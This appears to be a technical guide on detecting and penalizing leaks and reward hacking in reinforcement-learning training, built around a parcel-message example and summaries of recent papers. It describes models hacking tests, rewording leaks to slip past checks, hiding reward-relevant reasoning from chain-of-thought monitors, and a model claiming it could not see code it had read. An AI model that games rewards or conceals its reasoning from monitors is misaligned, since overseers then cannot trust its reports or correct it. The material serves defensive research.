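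*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) shows how to keep an answer out of generated text. The framework tests whether AI agents rely on evidence they were allowed to see, and a language model phrases the test questions. The model receives details such as the person, the date and the type of event, but never the correct answer. A program rejects any question that contains the answer or a document's identifier, and uses a fixed, neutral template after repeated failures.

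A developer can't withhold the warmth setting from the parcel policy. The rejection step would still suit the finished product, where the program can ask for another message and eventually send a standard letter. Flynt doesn't report how often the program rejects questions, and the framework doesn't train a model.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose naming the setting adds *g* to a message's score. The check has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and each flagged message loses a penalty *L*. On average, a leaking message gains *g* and loses *rL*, while an honest message loses *fL*. Leaking therefore pays less than honesty only when

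(*r* − *f*) × *L* > *g*

If a leak scores 0.95 and an honest message 0.50, *g* is 0.45. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Recall | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.48 |
| 76% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 5.63 |
| 2% | None is large enough |

The recall used to set the penalty has to be measured on the form of leak being deterred. A check that catches every "warmth 0.8" but only one synonym in ten needs a penalty of 5.63 to deter the synonyms. With that penalty, each false alarm takes away more than ten times the reward the honest message earned.

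Setting a flagged message's reward to zero is the same as subtracting its score. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, a leak then earns (1 − *r*) × 0.95 on average, and an honest message earns (1 − *f*) × 0.50. If there are no false positives, a leak still earns more than an honest message when recall is below 1 − 0.50/0.95, or about 47%.

That recall threshold depends on how well honest messages score. If they score 0.80, recall of 16% is enough, but if they score 0.20, it has to reach 79%. Zeroing is therefore weakest on requests that are hard for the policy, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Zeroing also works only if zero is a low score. If the reward is minus the distance from the target, zero is the highest possible score, so zeroing a leak would reward it.

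The size of the penalty can depend on a probe's score. *hacktrace* (2026) trains a coding model with GRPO, uses a probe to estimate whether each output is a hack, and subtracts a multiple of the probe's score from that output's reward. Honest outputs usually lose a little reward too, so the paper tracks how much the penalty takes from honest, passing solutions late in training. A developer of the parcel policy could log the same figure for each warmth setting. If honest warm messages lose more than honest cold ones, the penalty is training the policy to be colder.

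### What GRPO does to the penalty

The condition above compares average rewards. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which can change the answer considerably.

Suppose one message in a group of eight leaks and the seven honest ones each score 0.50. If the check misses the leak, the leaking message scores 0.95 and has an advantage of +2.65. If the check catches it and sets its reward to zero, its advantage is −2.65. At recall *r*, its average advantage is 2.65 × (1 − 2*r*), so training reinforces leaking when recall is below 50%. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the threshold is 47%.

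In such a tied group, the size of the penalty makes no difference once it exceeds *g*. Penalties of 0.46 and 5 both put the leak last, with an advantage of −2.65. At 40% recall and with no false positives, the leak's average advantage with the division is still +0.53 however large the penalty is, even though a penalty above 1.13 should be enough under the first condition.

Honest scores seldom tie exactly, and when they differ, the size of the penalty matters. If the seven honest scores run from 0.42 to 0.58, a penalty of 0.46 that lowers a caught leak's score to 0.49 leaves it in the middle of the group, with an advantage of only −0.18. Setting the leak's score to zero instead gives an advantage of −2.54. The penalty should therefore put a caught leak clearly below the range of honest scores.

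The division also makes false alarms harmful. If the check wrongly flags one honest message in a tied group, that message gets an advantage of −2.65, even when the penalty is tiny. If the check tends to wrongly flag the phrase "warm wishes", for example, training pushes the policy away from that phrase as hard as it would from a real leak.

A penalty also works best early, while most messages in a group do not leak. Suppose all eight leak and the check catches six. The two it missed each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six it caught each get −0.58, so training reinforces whatever made the two hard to spot. If the check catches all eight, every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the leak.

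### Penalties compared with screening

Screening removes a flagged message from both the group's average and the update. It neither rewards nor penalizes the leaks it catches, but a leak it misses still gets its full advantage. At 95% recall, screening removes 95% of the training pressure towards leaking, but the remaining 5% still reinforces it.

Screening can also happen outside reinforcement learning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) filters out suspected hacks and then trains the model to imitate the remaining outputs. It also reports that, without screening, a small Qwen model trained on maths prompts with a loophole reached a true accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for the same model trained without the loophole.

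An open-source benchmark built on LeetCode programming problems directly compared penalties with screening. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, generating 16 answers per problem. The prompt mentioned that a function called "run_tests()" would evaluate the answer. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. After training with no countermeasure, it hacked in about 79%.

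The researchers tried five versions of the check: one that was always right, two that they made wrong on 10% and 30% of answers, a probe, and a judge using Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each version three times with penalties and three times with screening, for 15 runs of each method. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer.

With the perfect check, penalties kept hacking near zero and screening let through 0.9%. Both produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which the researchers couldn't fully explain. They suspect that hacking rose gradually under screening because the model kept rewriting the test function in answers that were already correct, and the check didn't flag those.

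With imperfect checks, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening did. Four of the screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one of the penalty runs. The number of runs is small, but the difference is in the direction expected from the arithmetic. It was clearest with the judge, which was right about only half of the answers during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Hacking took over in two of the three runs that used the judge for screening, while using it for penalties still gave some protection.

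With equally accurate checks, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (plausible range 0.3 to 4.3). Under both methods, less accurate checks made models worse at programming, and the judge clearly hurt performance.

The penalty run that failed illustrates the condition in practice. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.0. The check caught 90% of hacks and reduced them to 0.5, but the rest kept 3.5:

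average reward for a hack = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking had the higher expected reward whenever the model couldn't solve the problem. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.10. This is consistent with the condition, which requires a penalty above 3.75 for 90% recall, 10% false positives and a gain of 3.0.

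By the same reasoning, with a penalty of 3.0, none of the imperfect checks should have deterred hacking, yet models in most penalty runs did not learn to hack. The condition shows whether training pushes a model toward or away from hacking, but not whether a model that almost never tries a hack will discover it within 200 steps.

In some failed runs, the model may have learned to exploit the check. The judge made more mistakes on long answers, and in one screening run the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens while the judge's accuracy fell. Eventually the judge flagged nearly everything, so the few hacks it missed dominated the updates. In a run that used the probe, the hacks the probe missed had more code comments, some of them false. In runs where hacking took over, the check's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish, but there were too few such runs to be sure that evasion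 was the cause.

Penalties should also work better than screening on naming leaks, because their advantage comes from how each method treats the leaks it misses. The rates may differ, since copying a setting is much easier than rewriting a test function.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that penalties reduced hacking when they used a check that made almost no mistakes. A solved puzzle earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and a hack earned 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones reduced it more. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than a failure, so training still rewarded the model for cheating on puzzles it couldn't solve. Unlike the prompts, the penalties let the share of solved puzzles keep rising during training.

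### Withhold the main reward until the group is clean

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) presents a stricter method for backtests, which measure forecasting skill on past events. A model asked to rank shares as of December 2019 may draw on training data about how the market moved in 2020. Under this method, each answer lists its evidence with dates, and a claim counts as a leak if its information became available after the cutoff date. A second model corrects implausible dates, and a program compares them with the cutoff. This kind of leak raises the score by revealing the outcome through a memorized fact, whereas a naming leak raises it by revealing the setting.

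A simpler design would add the two goals together:

reward = α × leak reward + (1 − α) × prediction score

Zhang and Stadie reject this for three reasons. First, when GRPO divides by the spread of the combined reward, the part that varies more has more influence. If prediction scores spread ten times as widely as leak rewards, then with equal weights the leak reward has a tenth of the influence, and that influence shrinks as leaks become rare. Second, the two parts can conflict, because a leaking answer often predicts better. Third, any leak invalidates a backtest, so no gain in accuracy can justify one. The third reason is weaker for the parcel company, where stating a setting spoils only that message.

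Their alternative is a gate on the whole group. The policy writes 12 answers to each question. If any of them leaks, all 12 are scored on leaks alone:

leak reward = exp(−0.5*n*)

where *n* is the number of leaked claims. An answer with no leaks earns 1.00, one leak brings it down to 0.61, two to 0.37 and three to 0.22. Removing the last leak therefore earns more than removing any earlier one. Only when all 12 answers are clean does the group compete on prediction. The gate covers the whole group because GRPO compares answers with each other, and the comparison makes sense only if they share a goal.

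When 20% of answers leak, only 7% of groups are clean. The share of clean groups rises to 54% at a leak rate of 5% and to 89% at 1%, so training moves from the first goal to the second as leaks become rarer, without a schedule. In the run with the most leaks, no groups were clean at the start, half were clean by step 25, and 81% were clean at the end, after 211 steps.

A false alarm makes the gate withhold the main reward from an honest group. A check with a 2% false-positive rate would flag at least one answer in 22% of completely honest groups, and the model would learn nothing about the main task from those groups. With a 5% rate, 46% of honest groups would lose their main reward. Zhang and Stadie argue that no gain in performance can make leaking worthwhile under the gate, but their argument covers only leaks that the check catches. If the check misses the only leak in a group, that answer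 keeps its advantage in the competition for the main reward.

A policy can also avoid leaks by saying very little. An early version of the method used a weighted sum, and within 50 steps the share of evidence that the model cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. The model had begun to invent vague claims with safe dates. By step 200, more than 90% of its outputs were too malformed for the program to read. A later version produced three to five pieces of evidence where the untrained model had given seven to nine, with reasoning about half as long. The final version multiplies the prediction score by three guards:

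reward = prediction score × max(share of evidence cited, 0.2) × min(evidence items / 8, 1) × min(words of reasoning / 120, 1)

An answer with a prediction score of 0.80 that cites all its evidence, but has only four items and 60 words of reasoning, earns 0.80 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. In groups that contain a leak, clean answers also get a small bonus for citing plenty of evidence. For the parcel policy, an equivalent guard could multiply the reward by the share of required facts in the message, such as the new delivery date.

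The table compares the trained models with the same models before training, prompted to ignore information from after the cutoff. It also includes a method that involves no training. This method retrieves evidence from before the cutoff, checks each finished answer and rewrites it if necessary. The leak figures are shares of claims, and prediction scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Leaks, prompt only | Leaks, trained | Leaks, check and rewrite | Prediction score, prompt only → trained |
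|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, shares | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.584 → 0.625 |
| Qwen3, salaries | 8.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 0.607 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3, court cases | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.757 → 0.804 |
| Qwen3.5, shares | 12.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.690 → 0.630 |
| Qwen3.5, salaries | 11.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 |
| Qwen3.5, court cases | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.675 → 0.741 |

Training reduced leaks in every case and improved predictions in five of the six. The exception started with the most leaks, so hindsight probably raised its earlier score. Checking and rewriting left fewer leaks in five cases, but it needs extra model calls for every answer.

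These results support the combined changes more than the gate itself. Zhang and Stadie changed several things between versions and did not report a run that kept the final guards but replaced the gate with a weighted sum. A developer who expects few leaks and some false alarms could reasonably start with an ordinary penalty.

### Pay for helpfulness only when nothing leaks

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, apply a similar rule to each answer separately. They train models that write emails and messages for a user without revealing private facts to the wrong person. One judge decides which facts the message reveals, and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1:

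- if anything leaks, reward = −min(√(share of facts leaked) + helpfulness², 1)
- if nothing leaks, reward = *b* + (1 − *b*) × helpfulness²

Suppose a message reveals one of four private facts. It earns −0.50 if it is useless and −0.94 if its helpfulness is 2/3. Helpfulness lowers the reward for a leaking message, so the policy can't use it to offset the penalty for a leak. With *b* at 0.3, a clean message earns 0.30 if it is useless and 0.61 if its helpfulness is 2/3.

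The models learn by direct preference optimization, as Kim's did. The model that writes the final message learns to prefer answers with a reward of at least 0.5 to those below. Every leaking answer is therefore rejected, whatever the size of its penalty. The constant *b* sets how helpful a clean answer has to be. The judge uses four levels of helpfulness, and only the top level passes when *b* is 0, the top two when it is 0.3, and the top three when it is 0.45.

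The results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fit this reading. Before training, it leaked in 9.7% of answers and its helpfulness averaged 0.71. With *b* at 0, helpfulness rose to 0.82, but leaks rose to 12.1%. With *b* at 0.45, leaks fell to 6.3% and helpfulness was 0.74. A Mistral model improved more clearly, with leaks falling from 20.0% to between 9.4% and 11.4%. A Qwen model barely changed, from 13.9% to between 11.7% and 13.3%.

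The rule would be easy to reuse for naming leaks, and a false alarm would lose one message instead of a whole group. But private facts differ from tone settings in how models reveal them and how judges spot them, so these leak rates are weak evidence of what the parcel company should expect. The exact rewards would also matter more with GRPO, because it uses their values and not just whether they are above or below 0.5.

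### Keep the check out of the reward

A penalty on flagged outputs can fail completely against a form of leak that the check never catches. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. A very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The correct answer earned 1.0, and "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" each added 0.1. The check caught all of these words except "indeed". Trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. As with a naming leak such as "warmth 0.8", the policy earned reward just for writing these words, although they weren't settings from the prompt.

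The same thing happened with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number puzzles, where the check detected only the crudest way of tampering with the tests. The penalty eliminated that method, but the model used another in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the incentive condition predicts when recall is zero. Across six small tasks, screening also left high rates of hacking that the check couldn't detect.

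Ward and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and add two sets of parameters to the model. Unflagged answers train both sets, but flagged answers train only the second, which the developer removes after training. Since a flagged answer keeps its reward, evading the check earns no extra reward. On the number puzzles, the full model used the crude trick in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers removed the second set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

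The researchers chose tasks where penalties fail, so the experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their method often did worse than penalties on the main task, partly because useful learning can end up in the parameters they remove. It can also leave hacks in place if what the second set of parameters learns from flagged answers doesn't extend to unflagged ones. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers used simple rules as checks. They haven't tried the method in those experiments with a language-model judge, which a developer would need to catch synonyms.

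## How checks fail once the model is trained against them

A check that affects the reward also affects what the policy learns to write, so error rates measured before training apply to texts the policy no longer produces. If the check flags fewer messages, the policy may have stopped naming its settings, or it may be naming them in ways the check misses.

### Rewording

Suppose 20% of the messages in the parcel example state their settings, and that share never changes during training. The check catches 95% of the leaks that give numbers, such as "warmth 0.8", but only 10% of the leaks in ordinary words, such as "a cheerful, laid-back update". Only the mix of forms changes:

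| Stage | Leaks in numbers | Leaks in words | Leaks flagged, as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 18% | 2% | 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 17.3% |
| Late | 1% | 19% | 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.10 = 2.9% |

On a training chart, leaking would seem to have fallen by five-sixths, but the true leak rate is still 20%. The check's recall has dropped from 86.5% early in training to 14%, so the measured leak rate is only 2.9%. Correcting for recall doesn't help if the developer uses the old figure, because dividing 2.9% by 86.5% gives an estimated leak rate of about 3%.

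A penalty can cause this shift without the policy planning it. If the penalty satisfies the incentive condition for leaks in numbers but not for leaks in words, training makes leaks in words more common. Ward and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their model came to rely on the one rewarded word that the check didn't cover.

The clearest sign that the check is failing is that leaks become more common in the messages it passes. The share of unflagged messages that contain a leak rises from 3.3% early in training to 17.7% late in training.

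The best fix is to stop the judge from giving credit for leaks in words, for example by changing its instructions. Penalizing those leaks too may only encourage another form of leak. Either way, the developer should measure recall again.

### Words that fade from the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* or CoT, before the final text. Developers can check the CoT for signs of a leak, such as a remark that mentioning the warmth will raise the rating. A penalty that applies only to the final text can make such remarks disappear from the CoT too.

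This happened when lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles while penalizing a particular word:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − min(*a* × *n*, *b*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears in the final output, *a* is the penalty for each use and *b* is the largest possible penalty. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector. The researchers penalized "detector" only in the final output, but the word also became rarer in the reasoning and in some runs disappeared from it.

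In another puzzle, the model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had deliberately made the expected answer wrong. The model could succeed only by cheating, either by changing the program or by reading the expected answer, which the program stored under the name "ground truth". When the researchers penalized that phrase in the output, it almost disappeared from the reasoning too, but the model succeeded as often as before. It still read the stored value, but its reasoning typically called it the "answer".

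Neither phrase was a control variable, and the model had never earned reward for writing either. But it makes sense for the parcel policy to mention warmth while planning a message. If a penalty on the message also removed "warmth" from the reasoning, the developer would lose a record of how the policy uses its setting.

The researchers suggest two mechanisms. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the final text, so a habit learned for one can carry over to the other. The final text also depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that avoids a word makes that word less likely in the answer and tends to earn more reward. Tomek Korbak, commenting on the note, pointed out that training against a single word might simply make that word less likely everywhere.

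An experiment partly answers Korbak's objection. A judge read the model's explanations of its actions and penalized any talk of reading the checking program. The model then discussed reading the program less in its reasoning too. In most outputs, it wrote that it couldn't see the program's code, even though it read that code in the same turn.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautioned in a comment that the cheat was easy and probably needed little reasoning, that the model trained on a single task, and that cheating was the only way to succeed. The researchers had also designed the reward to cause concealment. In the judge experiment, the penalty score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the success rate also fell by 11 percentage points. Shah wrote that this could mean concealment reduces performance, or that the penalty actually reduced the bad behaviour. One of the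 researchers replied that a run four times as long lowered the score to 0.05 and had a success rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

To look for this problem, a developer can plot how often each setting appears in the reasoning. If mentions fall after the penalty begins but the policy still hits its targets, the reasoning has become a poor record of what the policy does. One possible remedy is to train separate models to write the reasoning and the final text. When lukemarks and colleagues tried a simple version, in five of ten runs "ground truth" appeared in the reasoning more often than under the ordinary penalty. Relying less on the reasoning and more on tests of the message and its score takes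 fewer resources.

### A penalty that reaches the reasoning

Penalizing the reasoning itself is riskier, and it can happen by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model:

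| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while hacking probably became more common. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained worth reading, but how much the model talked about hacking no longer indicated how often it hacked.

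When Google hid the reasoning from the reward in a comparable run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct penalty caused the drop. That run also showed no sign of the indirect spread that lukemarks and colleagues found in their puzzles. Because the behaviour studied was taking shortcuts rather than naming settings, the figures are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't predict what will happen with the parcel policy.

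Anthropic, like Google, has made this mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of one model's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A developer can guard against this by logging the exact text that the scorer and the leak check receive, and automatically stopping the run if that text includes any reasoning.

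Some developers may want to penalize the reasoning on purpose. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when training pressure was low. But according to lukemarks and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's work, such training can also lead a model to keep the unwanted behaviour in a form the monitor can't detect.

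Even reasoning that no one has penalized may reveal little about reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned reward. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while reasoning mainly about staying within it. Averaged across tasks and models, 87% of outputs were hacks, and a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of them. So if the parcel policy's reasoning never mentions the judge, that is weak evidence that the policy isn't naming settings for reward.

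Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy in which another language model compared outputs with different rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. When they added the description to the prompt during training, the models began to discuss it in their reasoning, and two measures of the monitor's success rose by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points.

The parcel company could use only the comparison, in which a model reads high-scoring and low-scoring messages to infer what raises the score. If the inference is that stating the tone raises it, the developer has a hypothesis to test. Adding that inference to the policy's prompt would be riskier, because it would reveal the leak to the policy.

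### Information without the word

A text can avoid every word on a check's list and still reveal the setting. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories and picked the one that went with a given secret word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version, the model writing the story had to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

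| Model | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained its secret word. For "violin", one model instead described an old stringed instrument and its bow.

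The stories behind the low figures in the last column also reveal information about the secret. The writers moved so far from it that the model reading the stories usually chose wrong, so reversing its choices would make most of them right. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds away in his car. Sonnet set most of its avoidance stories in lighthouses, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

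Stories leave a writer many choices, and each can reveal something about the secret. Short jokes revealed almost nothing, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret word was. A short message about a late parcel probably reveals more than a joke but less than a story. Holtzman and West used only single words as secrets and only models as readers, and the smallest models they tested showed no detectable leakage.

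Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, used secrets that look more like "warmth 0.8". They told eight commercial models to protect a number and then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers. For each model, they trained a smaller one to guess the secret from the replies. They measured how strongly a model avoided its secret as

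suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret number) / (how often chance would produce it)

A particular two-digit number would appear 1% of the time by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 has a suppression of 0.63, which corresponds to a model writing its secret only 0.37% of the time.

Models that suppressed the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly leak. Among the three models the researchers singled out as leaky, the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models.

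Stronger instructions could also make the secret easier to recover. When Opus had a one-line instruction to protect the number, 5% of the guessed digits were correct, no better than the 10% expected by chance. With a long, emphatic policy, 64% were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly whatever the wording.

A judge that only looks for the secret in the text would miss most of this. In a separate test with facts from a user's profile, Fairoze and colleagues scored each detector by its recall minus its false-positive rate. A judge that looked for explicit mentions scored 0.058, while a classifier trained on the model's outputs scored 0.319.

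The models in these experiments had instructions to keep the secret and received no reward for revealing anything. The parcel policy's setting, however, is supposed to affect the message. If a reader can tell a message written for warmth 0.8 from one written for 0.2, the control is probably working.

It is a problem when a message reveals its setting through something other than the requested tone. To test for this, a developer can collect messages that people rate as equally warm but that the policy wrote for different targets, then train a classifier to tell the targets apart. If the classifier is right on 75% of new pairs, the messages differ in some way that the ratings don't capture.

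That difference could be a real nuance of tone or a signal, such as a particular greeting. Removing the greeting and scoring the message again would show whether the greeting earns reward. If it does, the policy has found a reward hack, though not a naming leak.

False alarms can also train the model to avoid harmless words. The suppression formula can measure this if the word's rate before training replaces the chance rate. If "warm" appeared in 5% of messages before training and 0.5% afterwards, its suppression is 0.90. If the word disappears mainly at high warmth settings, its absence becomes a clue to the setting. The best fix is to narrow the pattern so that it doesn't penalize harmless uses.

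### A reading of zero

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) show why a low reading from a monitor doesn't prove that training against it worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems, each with one test that the model could see. The easiest hack was to write a program that just returned the answer to that test. They also ran hidden tests, which never affected the reward, to measure how often the model hacked.

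Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer, because an answer copied from the visible test is available from the start. Each cut the model's reasoning short, made it answer immediately several times, and counted how often those answers matched its final one. Early matches reduced the reward. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other did it only once, a quarter of the way through. The third monitor was a probe.

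All three had passed a trial on saved outputs. Given one output with the hack and one without, they rated the hack as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained three models against each monitor:

| Monitor | Median reading after training | Share of outputs that hacked, in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 in every run | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
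| One cut | 0 in every run | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |
| Probe | Almost 0 in every run | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |
| None (one run) | – | 98.4% |

The runs in each row differ only in their random seed. With the single cut, the median reading was zero both in a run with a 9.4% hacking rate and in one with a 93.0% rate. The average reading was no more useful, at 0.02 in the run with the most hacking and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two. In the hacking runs, the reasoning often began with general remarks about planning, and the model settled on an answer only after the point where the monitor took its reading.

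The probe failed because in the trial it read the activations at the end of the program, but in training it read them after an extra question and answer that the training code added. Its output in training was almost zero from the first recorded step, before the policy had time to learn to evade it.

A developer can catch this kind of fault before training by sending a few planted leaks through the actual training code. If the log shows that a message containing "warmth 0.8" didn't lose reward, the check isn't working in that code, even if it worked well on saved messages. A reading that starts well above zero and falls later needs a different test, such as labeling recent outputs by hand.

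The experiment has limits. Zhou and Tao ran each monitor only three times, enough to show that both outcomes occur but not how often. The penalty also depended on how each answer compared with others in its group, so it always favoured settling later than the rest, which made a zero easy to reach. A program with enough memorized answers could also pass their hidden tests.

### Pressure on a different feature

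A penalty can remove the behaviour it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a reward model and a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The model was trained four times with λ set to 0, four times with λ set to 4, and four times with λ set to 8. When λ is 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points.

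The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

A reward model may favour several superficial features. When a penalty discourages one of them, training can increase another that still raises the reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. In the parcel example, the policy might stop writing "warmth 0.8" and start adding four exclamation marks to every message, because the judge counts those as warm too. The text check would correctly find no naming leaks.

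The researchers sort the possible outcomes by whether true quality improved and whether another unwanted feature changed. For the parcel policy, true quality could be how closely people think the message matches the target tone:

| Match to the target tone | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No benefit | Substitution |
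| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There is a proof that no score based on a fixed set of texts can reliably tell whether a penalty succeeded or led to substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every text in the set. The policy writes new texts after the penalty, and the fixed set doesn't show what they look like. For the same reason, a leak check can keep its 95% recall on 250 planted leaks while missing most of the leaks the current policy writes.

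A developer can distinguish the outcomes by testing on the trained policy's own outputs while tracking several features. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to establish success. They recommend testing a change on at least two starting models and reporting shifts in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. The parcel company could also track exclamation marks, apologies and emotion words. If one of them rises after the penalty begins and people don't rate the messages as closer to the target, the developer should correct the judge's bias toward that feature before adding another penalty.

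### Checks that stay out of training

These results support keeping a second check that never affects the reward. In the rewording example, a held-out check that catches 80% of both forms would flag 16% of messages throughout, while the share flagged by the training check falls from 17.3% to 2.9%. But the held-out check needs different weaknesses from the training check, or both figures would fall together and seem to confirm each other.

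The average gap between the training judge's scores and a blind judge's scores can reveal leaks without a list of the forms a leak can take. If leaks raise the training judge's score by 0.18 in 20% of messages, they add 0.036 to the average gap, however the policy words them. A sample of 1,000 messages can detect that increase if the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.15, because the average is then accurate to about ±0.01. This works only if leaks don't affect the blind judge's score.

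Using a held-out check to choose between policies can make it less reliable, even if the check never enters the reward. If a company trains ten policies and releases the one with the lowest reading on the check, it favours policies that happen to evade it. The company can avoid this by keeping another test for the final decision and using it only once.

People should also label fresh outputs from the current policy at regular intervals, including messages that the check passed. The two groups together give an estimate of the leak rate:

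leak rate = (share flagged × share of flagged messages that leak) + (share unflagged × share of unflagged messages that leak)

Suppose that late in training in the rewording example, 2.9% of messages are flagged, every flag is correct, and people find leaks in 35 of 200 unflagged messages (17.5%). The estimated overall leak rate is 0.029 × 1 + 0.971 × 0.175, or about 20%, which matches the true rate. The plausible range for the unflagged messages is about 13% to 23%. Early in training, 200 unflagged messages would contain about seven leaks, with a range of 2% to 7%. Labeling 200 messages at each stage is therefore enough to show this change, but not to find a rare leak reliably.

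When the held-out check or the labels disagree with the training check, the developer should return to a version of the policy from before the disagreement began and change what earns reward. Adding the held-out check to the penalty might reduce the measured leaks again, but the developer would then need a new check to find out whether the leaks had stopped.
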